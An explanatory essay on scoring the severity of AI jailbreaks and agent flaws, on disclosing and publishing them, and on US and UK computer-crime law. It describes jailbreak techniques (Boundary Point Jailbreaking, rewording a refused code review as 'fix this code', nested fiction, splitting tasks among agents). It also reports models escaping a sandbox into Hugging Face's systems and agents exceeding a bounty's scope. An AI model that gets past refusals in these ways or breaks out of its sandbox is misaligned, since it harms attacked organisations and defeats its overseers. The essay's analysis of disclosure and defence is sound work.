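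Resilient Cyber favors having the severity scale managed outside the AI companies, by a group such as OWASP, the nonprofit behind the web-testing guide. OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which covers AI flaws more broadly and starts with risks from agents. Its founding members include people from NIST, the National Security Agency, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The newsletter's author is a founding member too, so this recommendation also comes from someone with a stake in it.

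### When rivals improve

A falling score seems harmless in the case of Log4Shell, because by the time every scanner could find the flaw, defenders had those scanners and a patch. This happens often in cybersecurity. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice.

Measuring a jailbreak's severity only by the capability it adds over existing tools can miss gains that accumulate across releases. Suppose each new model, once jailbroken, can break into 10% more companies than the best tool already available. Each jailbreak would show only a small gain, but after ten releases attackers could break into about 2.6 times as many companies (1.1<sup>10</sup> ≈ 2.59).

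A related question is whether the baseline should include jailbroken rival models. FAR.AI broke two models for under $300 each. If what those models can do once jailbroken counts as widely available, one company's weak safeguards lower the measured severity of every other company's jailbreaks. That is fair when a vendor is deciding how urgently to fix its own model, because attackers could switch to the weaker one, but it is misleading when a government is estimating the total danger.

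A scorer could avoid this by reporting capability gain twice, once against today's tools and once against the tools available on a fixed date. The first figure would show what a single fix could achieve, and the second would show how much more attackers can do now than they could on that date.

### What a total can hide

Two very different jailbreaks can get the same initial level if their scores add up to the same total. Suppose the first produces expert-level exploits for one particular vulnerability, but only after months of work by a specialist, who keeps the technique secret. It scores 4 for capability gain and zero on the other axes. The second gives slight help with a few tasks, takes some effort to use and is moderately hard to find. It scores 1 on each axis, which also totals 4.

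Adding points has some logic, because if each point stands for a several-fold increase, it is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. With a threefold increase per point, both jailbreaks come to 3<sup>4</sup> = 81. That is reasonable when the harm depends on gain, breadth, ease and availability together, as with a tool that criminals sell to each other.

The calculation works badly when the attacker is a well-funded state. An intelligence service may need only one exploit, can work on it for months, and has no reason to publish its method. For that attacker, the first jailbreak is much worse. Anthropic can raise the level at its discretion in this case, but the result then depends on someone noticing the danger rather than on the calculation.

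Ease and discoverability can also change quickly. A secret technique's discoverability score can rise from zero to the maximum as soon as someone posts it online. New techniques are also getting easier to find. CNAS describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method that the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. The attacker starts with a batch of harmful prompts that the model refuses. Randomly distorting the prompts lets some of them through, and the attacker uses the share that gets through to judge whether a change to the attack text has helped. The attacker then gradually removes the distortions while improving the text, until undistorted prompts work. In April, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing.

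CVSS handles such changes by keeping threat metrics separate from the base score, and it lists the individual settings alongside the total. Anthropic's scale would benefit from both practices. A reader who saw "4, 0, 0, 0" next to "1, 1, 1, 1" would see that the two jailbreaks needed different responses.

### Severity and urgency

Even for access flaws, a high CVSS score is a poor guide to which to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone reduced risk no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced patching rules based on CVSS with a decision process that considers, among other things, whether attackers are exploiting the flaw. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days.

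The CJS scale has an advantage here because ease of weaponization and discoverability give some indication of how soon an attack might happen. But it doesn't account for the agent's setting. The same jailbreak is a smaller problem in a support agent that can only read opening hours than in one that controls a company's servers. CVSS has environmental metrics for such differences, but Resilient Cyber notes that most organizations never adjust their scores.

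### Each scale on the other kind of attack

Request A scores 0.0 under CVSS because it has no impact on the shop's system: the customer reads nobody's data, alters nothing and leaves the shop running. A scorer could argue that getting past a refusal slightly harms the agent's integrity, which would raise the score to 4.3, but that score would be the same whether the model told a rude joke or wrote working ransomware. Any flaw that the customer later exploits at the other company has its own CVSS score, which doesn't reflect the agent's help in finding it.

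The CJS scale has the opposite problem, because it doesn't measure how much access an attacker gains. In request B, the customer gets an address but no hacking skill, so capability gain is zero and scoring stops. The same would happen if the agent handed over a million addresses. The two scales rate the Instagram hijackings of 2026 very differently. The attackers needed no login and no action by the victim, and they could both read private messages and change accounts. With those settings, CVSS version 3.1 gives at least 9.1, which is Critical. On Anthropic's CJS scale, the same attack is CJS-0, because asking a support tool to reset a password requires no jailbreak and teaches the attacker nothing.

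The 2025 espionage campaign is hard to score even on the scale meant for it. The group used mostly open-source tools, which suggests a low capability gain. But Claude did most of the tactical work at a speed no human team could match, and Anthropic's top score covers jailbreaks that significantly accelerate experts. Scorers could reach very different levels depending on whether they look for new techniques or saved labor. Future versions of the scale should measure these separately, since agents may give skilled attackers far more labor than new knowledge.

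Some attacks need both scores. When a customer jailbreaks the support agent into attacking the retailer's order database, the retailer can score the exposed database with CVSS and the vendor can score the jailbreak on the CJS scale. Averaging the two would hide which repair is more urgent.

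## Who should be told, what can be repaired and what may be published?

Suppose one researcher finds that the retailer's support agent gives out other shoppers' addresses, as in request B. Another finds a prompt that gets the vendor's model to plan break-ins and write the attack code, as in request A. The usual practice in software security is coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishing after a repair or an agreed delay. This suits the address leak well, but almost every step is hard to apply to the jailbreak.

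| Step | Address leak | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | One invented customer record | Evidence of dangerous help, which may itself be dangerous |
| Recipient | The retailer | The vendor, and any other vendor whose models have the same weakness |
| Repair | A change to the database query | New training or a new classifier, which variants may get past |
| Deadline | Can end when the retailer fixes the query | No clear date on which the repair is complete |
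| People to notify | Customers whose records leaked | Usually nobody who can be identified in advance |
| Publication after repair | Helps other deployers find the same mistake | May also help attackers use models that nobody has fixed |

### Proving the problem

The first researcher can prove the leak without seeing a real customer's data. They open two accounts and place an order from one under an invented name and address. Then they log in to the other and ask the agent for that address. If the agent provides it, the retailer is not checking who owns the record.

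Anthropic asks for similar restraint in the May 2026 rules of its bug bounty program. Researchers must do no more than they need to show that a flaw exists, and must not attack other people's accounts or keep data they come across. They must also provide steps that Anthropic can reproduce. Because an agent's refusals vary, a careful report would include the exact wording of the prompts and the number of attempts.

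A jailbreak that unlocks help with weapons has no equivalent of the invented address. An incorrect recipe proves little, but a correct one is dangerous no matter who asked for it, and it takes an expert to tell them apart. Rich Barton-Cooper, who wrote *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* with Gleave, faced this problem in October 2025 when he reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, then called xAI. He sent screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon.

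Hacking skills are easier to test safely, because researchers can plant flaws in their own code and see whether the model finds them. Katie Moussouris, the security executive who read Amazon's report on Fable 5, described such a test (quoted in Willison, 2026). The researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but the researchers then asked it to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the patches.

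The test harmed nobody, but people could still argue that Amazon had not found a jailbreak. Moussouris pointed out that fixing bugs is what coding models are for. Amazon could have made a stronger case by getting Fable 5 to find a serious, unknown flaw in widely used software. But then its researchers would have had to keep a real means of attack secret and report a second flaw to the software's maker.

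A researcher can avoid some of this by sending the vendor the prompt with a mild example and leaving the dangerous tests to the vendor's staff. However, the vendor may then dismiss the report because it thinks the prompt unlocks only something harmless.

### Finding someone to tell

The retailer is the obvious party to tell about the address leak, because it runs the agent and owns the database. It can usually fix the leak alone, but it may need to tell the vendor if the model behaved strangely.

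The jailbreak should be reported to the vendor, and possibly to several vendors. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw in more than one AI service to report it to each company separately. The companies' procedures differ greatly. Under its bug bounty rules, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days, but jailbreak reports go to a separate email address, and the rules set no deadline for a reply.

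Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing but is more open, according to Gleave. Anyone can submit a report without signing a nondisclosure agreement. Researchers may tell other affected vendors, and may publish once they agree on timing with Anthropic.

Anthropic's biology program forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent, and OpenAI's equivalent puts all findings under a nondisclosure agreement. Neither agreement clearly allows a researcher to warn a rival vendor, which could delay repairs for the jailbreaks that work on the most models.

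Google relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found a thumbs-down button with the labels "Offensive/Unsafe" and "Took a harmful action". Users who pressed it got no acknowledgment and could not track their report. A form for legal complaints was also inadequate, because it let users report a particular answer but not describe the method used to get it. Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI on chemical weapons received only an automated reply.

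Gleave suggests that vendors may ignore reports partly because they fear lawsuits. A record that a company knew of a danger could later help prove negligence. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it explains any particular vendor's silence. A small team that received more reports than it could handle would also leave some unanswered. Both authors report jailbreaks themselves, so they would benefit if vendors treated people who do so better.

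### What a repair achieves

Once the retailer's server takes the customer number from the login, no wording of the request can get another customer's address. The researcher can repeat the test with the two accounts, and the retailer can search its logs for earlier queries in which one customer's session fetched another customer's record.

A vendor's repair can work well against the reported technique. Anthropic's new classifier blocked nearly all attempts that used Amazon's technique, and Anthropic says the few answers that got through were not detailed enough to help an attacker. Testing the repair against other techniques is harder because nobody can list them all.

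It is still "an open question", as Piao and colleagues put it, whether models can be patched the way software can. In an earlier case they mention, researchers told several vendors that a single invisible change to a text's encoding could mislead their language systems. Most of the vendors did not fix the problem at the time.

Mozilla's 0DIN program tested known jailbreaks on newer models and found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The drop is progress, but old techniques still worked on Fable 5, which had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had released. The count of 11 is a minimum, because testing ended early when Fable 5 was suspended. It also doesn't measure how much harm those 11 could do. 0DIN promotes a scanner for this kind of test, so it benefits from showing that old jailbreaks still work.

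A repair can also fail against the original prompts. "Inception", the nested-fiction jailbreak from the CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), may be an example. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, relays a complaint from a researcher who worked with CERT staff on seven jailbreaks. Two of the seven worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked both as resolved after he reported them. Shortly before the company's stock market launch, he tried Inception again and found Claude vulnerable to the same prompts. He says Anthropic has not answered him.

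This is one man's account, reported second-hand, and some of what the seven jailbreaks produced, such as recipes for Molotov cocktails, is easy to find elsewhere. But if he is right, Anthropic missed a problem that software companies routinely check for by keeping a test for each repaired bug and rerunning it before every release. A vendor could do the same for reported jailbreaks with little effort.

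Google defends its lack of a jailbreak program partly by arguing that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Gleave disagrees, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. Both can be right, since blocking one class of jailbreaks doesn't make a model resistant to persuasion in general.

One vendor's repair also doesn't protect other vendors' models. 0DIN (2026) lists a low-severity jailbreak that affects at least 12 models from six companies: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Mistral. Some of these models, such as Meta's Llama 3.3, are available for download. Meta can improve the next version, but it can't update the copies people already have.

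### How long should a researcher wait?

A deadline gives the company a reason to act and lets the researcher publish eventually. When Anthropic finds flaws in other organizations' software, it aims to share the details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch is released. It makes exceptions for compelling security reasons.

People who report flaws to Anthropic have less certainty about when they may publish. In its bug bounty rules, Anthropic supports their right to publish but asks them to tell nobody about the flaw until it gives written permission. It promises to act promptly but sets no date after which they may publish without that permission.

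A deadline of 30 or 45 days would be reasonable for the retailer's address leak, because the repair changes only one query. More complicated flaws take longer. Microsoft needed about four months to fix EchoLeak. 0DIN's entry for the jailbreak that affected six companies' models gives a disclosure date of December 18, 2025 and a publication date of July 10, 2026, 204 days later.

Waiting longer before publishing a jailbreak doesn't solve the main problem, which is that publishing after a missed deadline harms people who had no part in missing it. If the retailer ignores a report and the researcher publishes, the retailer's customers are at risk, but the retailer can still shut off the agent that afternoon. When a vendor ignores a jailbreak report, publication lets criminals use the jailbreak against companies that have no connection with the vendor. A researcher who cares about those companies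 therefore makes a less credible threat to publish, and the vendor may realize this.

A deadline could instead lead to wider private disclosure. After 30 days without a repair, for example, the researcher could inform the other affected vendors and a government agency but keep the prompt from the public. This would put some pressure on the vendor without giving attackers the prompt. Nondisclosure agreements would have to allow such reports, as Gleave also recommends.

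### Telling the people affected

If the retailer's logs show that only the researcher's two accounts were involved, no real customer's data has leaked and the retailer has nobody to notify. If other people exploited the flaw first, the retailer may have legal duties.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, an organization must report a personal data breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the organization must also tell the people affected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches.

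California's breach law, as amended from January 2026, requires companies to notify affected residents within 30 days of discovering a breach. But it covers only certain kinds of data, such as a name together with a Social Security number or medical information, and a name with a postal address is not enough. A leaked address could therefore require a report in Europe but not in California, although a stalking victim might care more about it than about a leaked card number.

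The rules on AI safety incidents mostly apply after serious harm. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

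Critical safety incidents under SB 53 include harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident. A customer who used the support agent to break into one company would rarely cause harm on that scale, and a researcher's private demonstration causes no harm. Getting past a safeguard does not by itself make a jailbreak a critical safety incident.

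| | Records reach the wrong person | A jailbreak gets past a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Report within 72 hours unless risk is unlikely; tell the people affected if risk is high | Report if it leads to a serious incident |
| California | Tell affected residents within 30 days, for listed kinds of data | Report within 15 days if it leads to a critical safety incident |

The difference makes some sense. People whose data has leaked can change a password, freeze their credit or watch for fraud, whereas the average company can do nothing with a public warning that some model has a new jailbreak. But a government agency could use such a warning to test rival models for the same weakness or alert the operators of power grids and banks.

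Anthropic has made voluntary commitments that partly fill this gap. After the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, the company promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the appropriate US officials and give them its new safeguards to test independently. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, it would start deploying preliminary defenses as soon as it confirmed the severity.

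These commitments are useful, but Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant and what counts as "quickly". The commitments are also made to the US government, although a jailbreak of Claude can just as easily harm organizations in other countries, such as a hospital in Brazil. Vendors usually notify outside targets only after monitoring has found an attack on them, as happened in the 2025 espionage campaign.

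### The case for publishing jailbreaks

Software researchers publish flaws because defenders usually gain more from the details than attackers do. Anthropic endorses this argument for software, and it also applies to the address leak. Once the retailer has fixed its query, other retailers can read the report, run the same two-account test and repair their own agents.

Some of the same benefits apply to jailbreaks. Other vendors can test their models, researchers can look for a common cause, and deployers can decide whether to trust a model with powerful tools. Publication also lets customers judge a vendor's safety claims. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test that Gleave's organization ran in July 2026, but his August article cites a universal jailbreak that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. Customers who knew only the first result would overestimate the model's safeguards.

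Keeping a technique secret also gives little protection once attackers know it. Criminals share jailbreak tutorials on forums, and Gleave cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so they can use AI to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. Publishing a technique that such groups already use does defenders little harm and may get the weakness behind it fixed.

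Companies that treat researchers badly may lose control of publication, because a researcher who gets no answer through official channels can quickly post a jailbreak prompt online. Gleave points to an independent researcher who publicly disclosed six Microsoft vulnerabilities, and blames such episodes on vendors that make legal threats or break their commitments.

Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, has generally favored openness. According to the show notes of a Latent Space interview, his hacker collective, BT6, is committed to "radical transparency" and open source, and he predicted a tactic from the 2025 espionage campaign 11 months before Anthropic disclosed it. In that tactic, one jailbroken agent divides a malicious task among others. If he did predict it, public discussion of jailbreaks can give defenders an early warning, though this one evidently did not stop the attack.

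### The case for withholding them

The case for publishing software flaws depends on the people at risk being able to act on the information, for example by patching their web server. The company that the retailer's customer wants to attack has no patch to install, because the weakness is in someone else's agent.

Publication also makes the technique available to people who could not have found it, which is why Anthropic includes discoverability in its severity scale. Even if an expert needed three months to develop a prompt, a beginner can copy it in a few seconds. If the prompt works on several companies' models, or on a model that people have downloaded, one vendor's repair won't make it safe to publish.

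These arguments are strongest when the jailbreak uses a new technique and gives substantial help with something very harmful. They are weak when it only produces rude jokes or when the prompt has been on social media for a year, so a general rule for or against publication would be wrong in many cases.

Researchers can often publish most of what the public needs without including the prompt. Gleave proposes that nondisclosure agreements should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but let researchers describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable delay. A report could name the affected models, give success rates and explain how the vendor responded. Attackers could still use the success rates to choose which model to try first. Withholding the prompt also makes the claims harder to check, since other researchers can't repeat the test.

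A jailbreak claim can be disputed even when the researcher publishes examples. In June 2026, Pliny posted what he said was a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic denied that his examples showed a real jailbreak of its core safety systems, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. If the prompt is secret, outsiders have even less evidence to judge the claim.

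The following month, Pliny reportedly withheld a jailbreak that worked on all the major models. The account is secondhand, and its main claim is hard to test without the prompt. If the jailbreak did work that widely, he had good reason to withhold it despite his usual preference for openness, because publication would not have been safe until every major vendor had responded. But withholding a technique protects people only until someone else finds it, so the delay achieves little unless the vendors receive the technique before then.

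### A shared place to report

A researcher with such a jailbreak currently has to contact each vendor, negotiate separate terms and decide alone when to publish. Anthropic recognized part of this problem early and, in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, called for a process for model developers to disclose significant risks and fixes to one another. The Frontier Model Forum has since arranged an agreement to share such information among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outsiders can't tell how much the companies use the agreement, and Gleave wants the companies to make that public.

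Gleave's larger proposal is an independent clearinghouse modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which since 1988 has handled software flaws that affect several companies. The clearinghouse would accept jailbreaks year-round and grade them by a common standard. It would notify all affected vendors and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the vendors a limited period to respond. After that, it would help the researcher publish and receive credit.

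A clearinghouse for jailbreak reports would relieve researchers of decisions they are poorly placed to make and stop a single vendor from suppressing a report. It would also create a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and intelligence services would want to steal. The clearinghouse could reduce that risk by deleting prompts once vendors had turned them into tests, and by storing dangerous outputs only when graders needed them.

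In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and several other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process. The second researcher can use it to report a jailbreak that affects many vendors, but each vendor still decides whether to respond.

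## What does the law forbid in each case, and what may researchers test?

When a researcher tests a shop's agent by getting someone else's data out of the retailer's system, as in request B, that can be a crime. Getting a model to plan a break-in, as in request A, is mainly a breach of contract until somebody attempts the break-in. Companies' promises to protect researchers tend to cover the legally riskier tests of access but often leave out jailbreaks.

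### Gates up or down

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its central offense is intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or exceeding authorized access, and obtaining information as a result. The Act covers practically every computer connected to the internet. A first offense carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for financial gain or to further another crime, or took information worth more than $5,000.

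"Without authorization" describes outsiders who may not use the computer at all, while "exceeds authorized access" describes people who may use it but obtain information there that they are not entitled to. For years, US courts disagreed on whether the second phrase also covered people who looked at information they were allowed to see, but for a forbidden reason.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the answer in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a license plate for money. His login entitled him to see license-plate records, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the Act, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Supreme Court ruled in his favor.

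The Court adopted a "gates-up-or-down" test. Suppose an employee's account can open Folder Y but not Folder X. The employee violates the Act by getting a file from Folder X, but not by getting one from Folder Y, even if the employee wants it for a job application to a competitor. The Court warned that the government's broader reading could turn millions of ordinary people into criminals, including anyone who embellishes a dating profile against the site's terms.

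A password clearly counts as a gate, but the Court did not decide whether only technical barriers do, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*. The question matters for agents because some deployers protect data only with a written instruction to the model. Such an instruction is weaker than a password but more specific than a website's general terms.

### When request A becomes a crime

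The customer in request A is allowed to use the support chat. The jailbreak gets them text that the model would otherwise refuse to write, but it doesn't open a folder or database that was closed to them. *Van Buren* therefore makes it hard to call the jailbreak itself a federal hacking offense. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) takes the same view of people who misuse a site they may lawfully use. A researcher who jailbreaks a model from their own account is in the same position, as long as they don't attack anyone.

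If the customer uses the agent's plan to enter the other company's network, that is access without authorization, just as it would be without an AI's help. The Act also punishes attempts and conspiracies, so a failed break-in can be a crime too.

The company that the customer attacks might prefer to sue the AI vendor, which has more money than most intruders. The Act lets victims sue over a violation if, for example, they lost at least $5,000 within a year. But it bars suits over negligent design of software, so weak refusals alone would not support a claim under it. The company would have to sue under other law, such as ordinary negligence.

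Liability is less clear when nobody asked for the break-in. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox and compromised Hugging Face's production systems, taking roughly 17,000 actions in under two days. The firm suggests that a company could be liable under the Act's recklessness clause if it deliberately disabled safety guardrails but left its models connected to outside networks. But the clause still requires someone to *intentionally* access a computer without authorization, and recklessness is enough only for the resulting damage. At the end of July, the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) knew of no case on criminal liability for autonomous hacking by AI agents.

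### Is an unguarded record off limits?

Request B fits the Act much better. The other customer's address is in a database, which the Court gave as an example of an area that can be off limits. The customer making the request may use the shop's system but has no right to this record.

The customer's lawyer could reply that the gate was up, because the agent gave the record to anyone who asked. A similar question arose after Andrew Auernheimer and an associate collected about 114,000 iPad owners' email addresses from AT&T's website in 2010 by trying one device number after another. A jury convicted Auernheimer under the Act. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, so it did not decide whether he had broken the Act.

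The case against the customer is stronger if they persuaded the agent to ignore an instruction to protect other people's records, since that suggests they knew the records were off limits. The Act also requires intent, which is missing when a customer asks about their own order and receives a stranger's address by mistake.

### Do prompt attacks violate the Act?

The most detailed analysis is *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar. They argue there is a reasonable case that both direct and indirect prompt injection violate the CFAA, though much depends on how courts apply *Van Buren* to language models. Their definition of direct injection includes jailbreaks that a user types into a chat.

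The clearest violation is by an attacker who has no right to use the model at all, for example because they got around a login. For someone with a valid account, Albert and colleagues find two possible readings of *Van Buren*:

- The attacker must *enter* a closed area. Someone who only types into a chat they may use has entered nothing new. They resemble a thief who talks through a closed door and fools the person inside into revealing a secret.
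- The attacker need only *obtain* information from an area that is off limits. Under this reading, getting past a safety filter or an earlier instruction might be enough.

They group prompts that make a model write bomb instructions with prompts that extract private training data, but the difference between the two seems important. A customer's address or a hidden system prompt is already in the system before the attacker asks for it, so it can be in an off-limits area. An exploit written on request does not exist until the model writes it. Even the second reading therefore fits request B much better than request A.

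Other clauses of the Act cover damage, which includes impairing data or a service but usually not leaking a secret. Someone who plants text that makes an agent delete a user's calendar could be liable even if they learn nothing from it.

The offense of obtaining information is harder to apply to planted text. In an attack like EchoLeak, the victim's own assistant opens files that the victim is allowed to read, so the person who accesses the data is innocent and the attacker never logs in. Albert and colleagues think liability is less likely here, and Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, argues that cybercrime law fails to cover such attacks. A separate federal statute may narrow this gap, because it treats anyone who willfully causes another person to commit a prohibited act as if they had done it themselves. A prosecutor could argue that this covers a thief who uses an unwitting employee's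 assistant.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first federal appeals ruling on AI agents and authorization concerned an AI assistant that had not been jailbroken. The assistant is an optional part of Comet, Perplexity's web browser, and can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity not to let its AI products use the Amazon store, and sued in November 2025. A trial court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site, but the Ninth Circuit lifted that order in August 2026, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains.

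The appeals judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the assistant is a tool. The user's own browser sent the requests, so the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. The court left this ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

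This reasoning suggests that the customer in request B cannot blame the agent for the lookup. But the analogy is imperfect, because a support agent queries the database from the retailer's own servers, whereas Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges also said they were not creating a general legal regime for AI agents. They noted that Amazon can still restrict its users through its terms of service.

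### The United Kingdom

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense to use a computer with intent to get access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. Access is unauthorized if the person neither controls it nor has consent from someone who does. This definition does not mention gates, which removes much of the doubt about request B. In a 1999 case about an American Express employee, the House of Lords held that permission to view some customers' accounts did not extend to others.

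British law may also apply to request A earlier than US law does. Since 2015, it has been an offense to obtain a program or data intending to use it for hacking. A customer who gets attack code from the support agent and plans to use it could therefore be guilty before trying to access the other company's network. A researcher who obtains the same code only to test the model lacks that intent, but would have to be careful about sharing it, because supplying such material is an offense if the supplier believes somebody is likely to use it for hacking.

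Parliament wrote no defense for good-faith research into the 1990 Act. British testers have therefore depended on the owner's consent and on prosecutors' discretion.

### Contracts and account bans

Breaking a usage policy can still have serious consequences. LinkedIn failed to use the CFAA to stop a company called hiQ from copying public profiles, but a court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray.

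A vendor would find it harder to sue the shopper in request A. The shopper may have agreed to the retailer's terms without seeing the vendor's, and the vendor would have to prove a loss. The vendor could more easily use its contract with the retailer to require the retailer to control its users or lose access to the model.

Vendors usually punish individual account holders with a ban, which takes effect at once and needs no court. A ban may also make later access illegal. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held in 2016 that the company Power Ventures lacked authorization when it kept accessing Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter, even though users had shared their logins with it. A jailbreaker who returns under a false name after a ban might therefore commit an offense even if the jailbreak itself was not one. It is uncertain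 how far this applies after *Van Buren*, especially if the vendor sent only a standard notice and lets anyone open a new account.

Bans are a particular problem for safety researchers because their tests can look just like misuse. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage such research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. A banned researcher can't finish the study or check whether a fix works. But companies have a reason to be strict. A criminal can also claim to be a researcher, and a company that waited for proof would let some attackers keep their access.

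### What protects researchers

Good intentions are no defense under the CFAA. Albert and colleagues explain that the Act's test is whether someone meant to access the computer, regardless of whether they also meant to help its owner. The researcher who tests the retailer's agent with two of their own accounts harms no customer, but the retailer may not have agreed to the test.

The Justice Department partly addressed this in 2022 by announcing that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Act. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, who can change it, and does not stop a company from suing.

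Many companies therefore publish their own safe harbors. IBM (2025) protects good-faith testing of a "security flaw or vulnerability" if the testing is designed to avoid harm. This wording closely follows the Justice Department's policy. An address leak clearly qualifies, but a jailbreak does so only if it counts as a security flaw, which many vendors deny. OpenAI invites good-faith hackers to report vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws, but its public reward programs exclude jailbreaks.

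A researcher accepted into Anthropic's or OpenAI's private jailbreak program for biology may try to get forbidden answers from a model, but acceptance does not authorize them to look at another customer's data.

In March 2024, a group of 23 experts led by Shayne Longpre proposed a safe harbor that would cover both kinds of testing. Vendors would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed disclosure rules. They would also protect researchers from account suspensions, for example by letting universities or other trusted bodies vet them in advance and by offering a fair appeal. More than 350 other people signed a letter supporting legal protection for such research. Vetting would help vendors tell researchers from criminals, but it could exclude skilled people without a university or employer to vouch for them.

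In January 2026, the bug bounty platform HackerOne introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, an industry framework (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reported that it is meant to extend earlier protections to AI safety and to unintended outputs that can affect security. The framework could close much of the gap in protection for jailbreak research, but only at companies that adopt it.

| Protection | Testing access to data | Testing jailbreaks | Whom it binds |
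|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department policy | Yes | Only if a jailbreak counts as a security flaw | Federal prosecutors |
| IBM's safe harbor | Yes | Only if a jailbreak counts as a security flaw | IBM |
| Private biology programs | No | Yes, for accepted researchers | The vendor running the program |
| Proposal by Longpre and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with protection from bans | Vendors that agree to it |
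| HackerOne's AI framework | Yes, in AI systems | Yes, in good faith | Organizations that adopt it |

A researcher who looks for jailbreaks may therefore have no promise that the vendor won't sue them or close their account, while one who looks for leaks can often get permission first.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

A researcher who has a company's permission to test its systems can still disagree with the company about what that permission covers. In October 2026, Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

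The agents worked under Anthropic's bug bounty program and got into its internal systems through flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for sales and administration. They reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and internal chats about advanced models. This account comes from a draft report that the Washington Post reviewed, as relayed by a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

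Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or the model weights. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The 12-hour figure may therefore cover only the successful part of the work.

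Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the rules, failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerating the national security implications. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

Anthropic's bounty rules let researchers do only as much as it takes to show that a flaw exists. Opening one salary record might be enough to prove that an intruder could read them all, while browsing through hundreds would go well beyond that. Cathedral's agents reached several kinds of data, but they may have looked only briefly at each system or explored widely. The system logs could show which, but they are not public.

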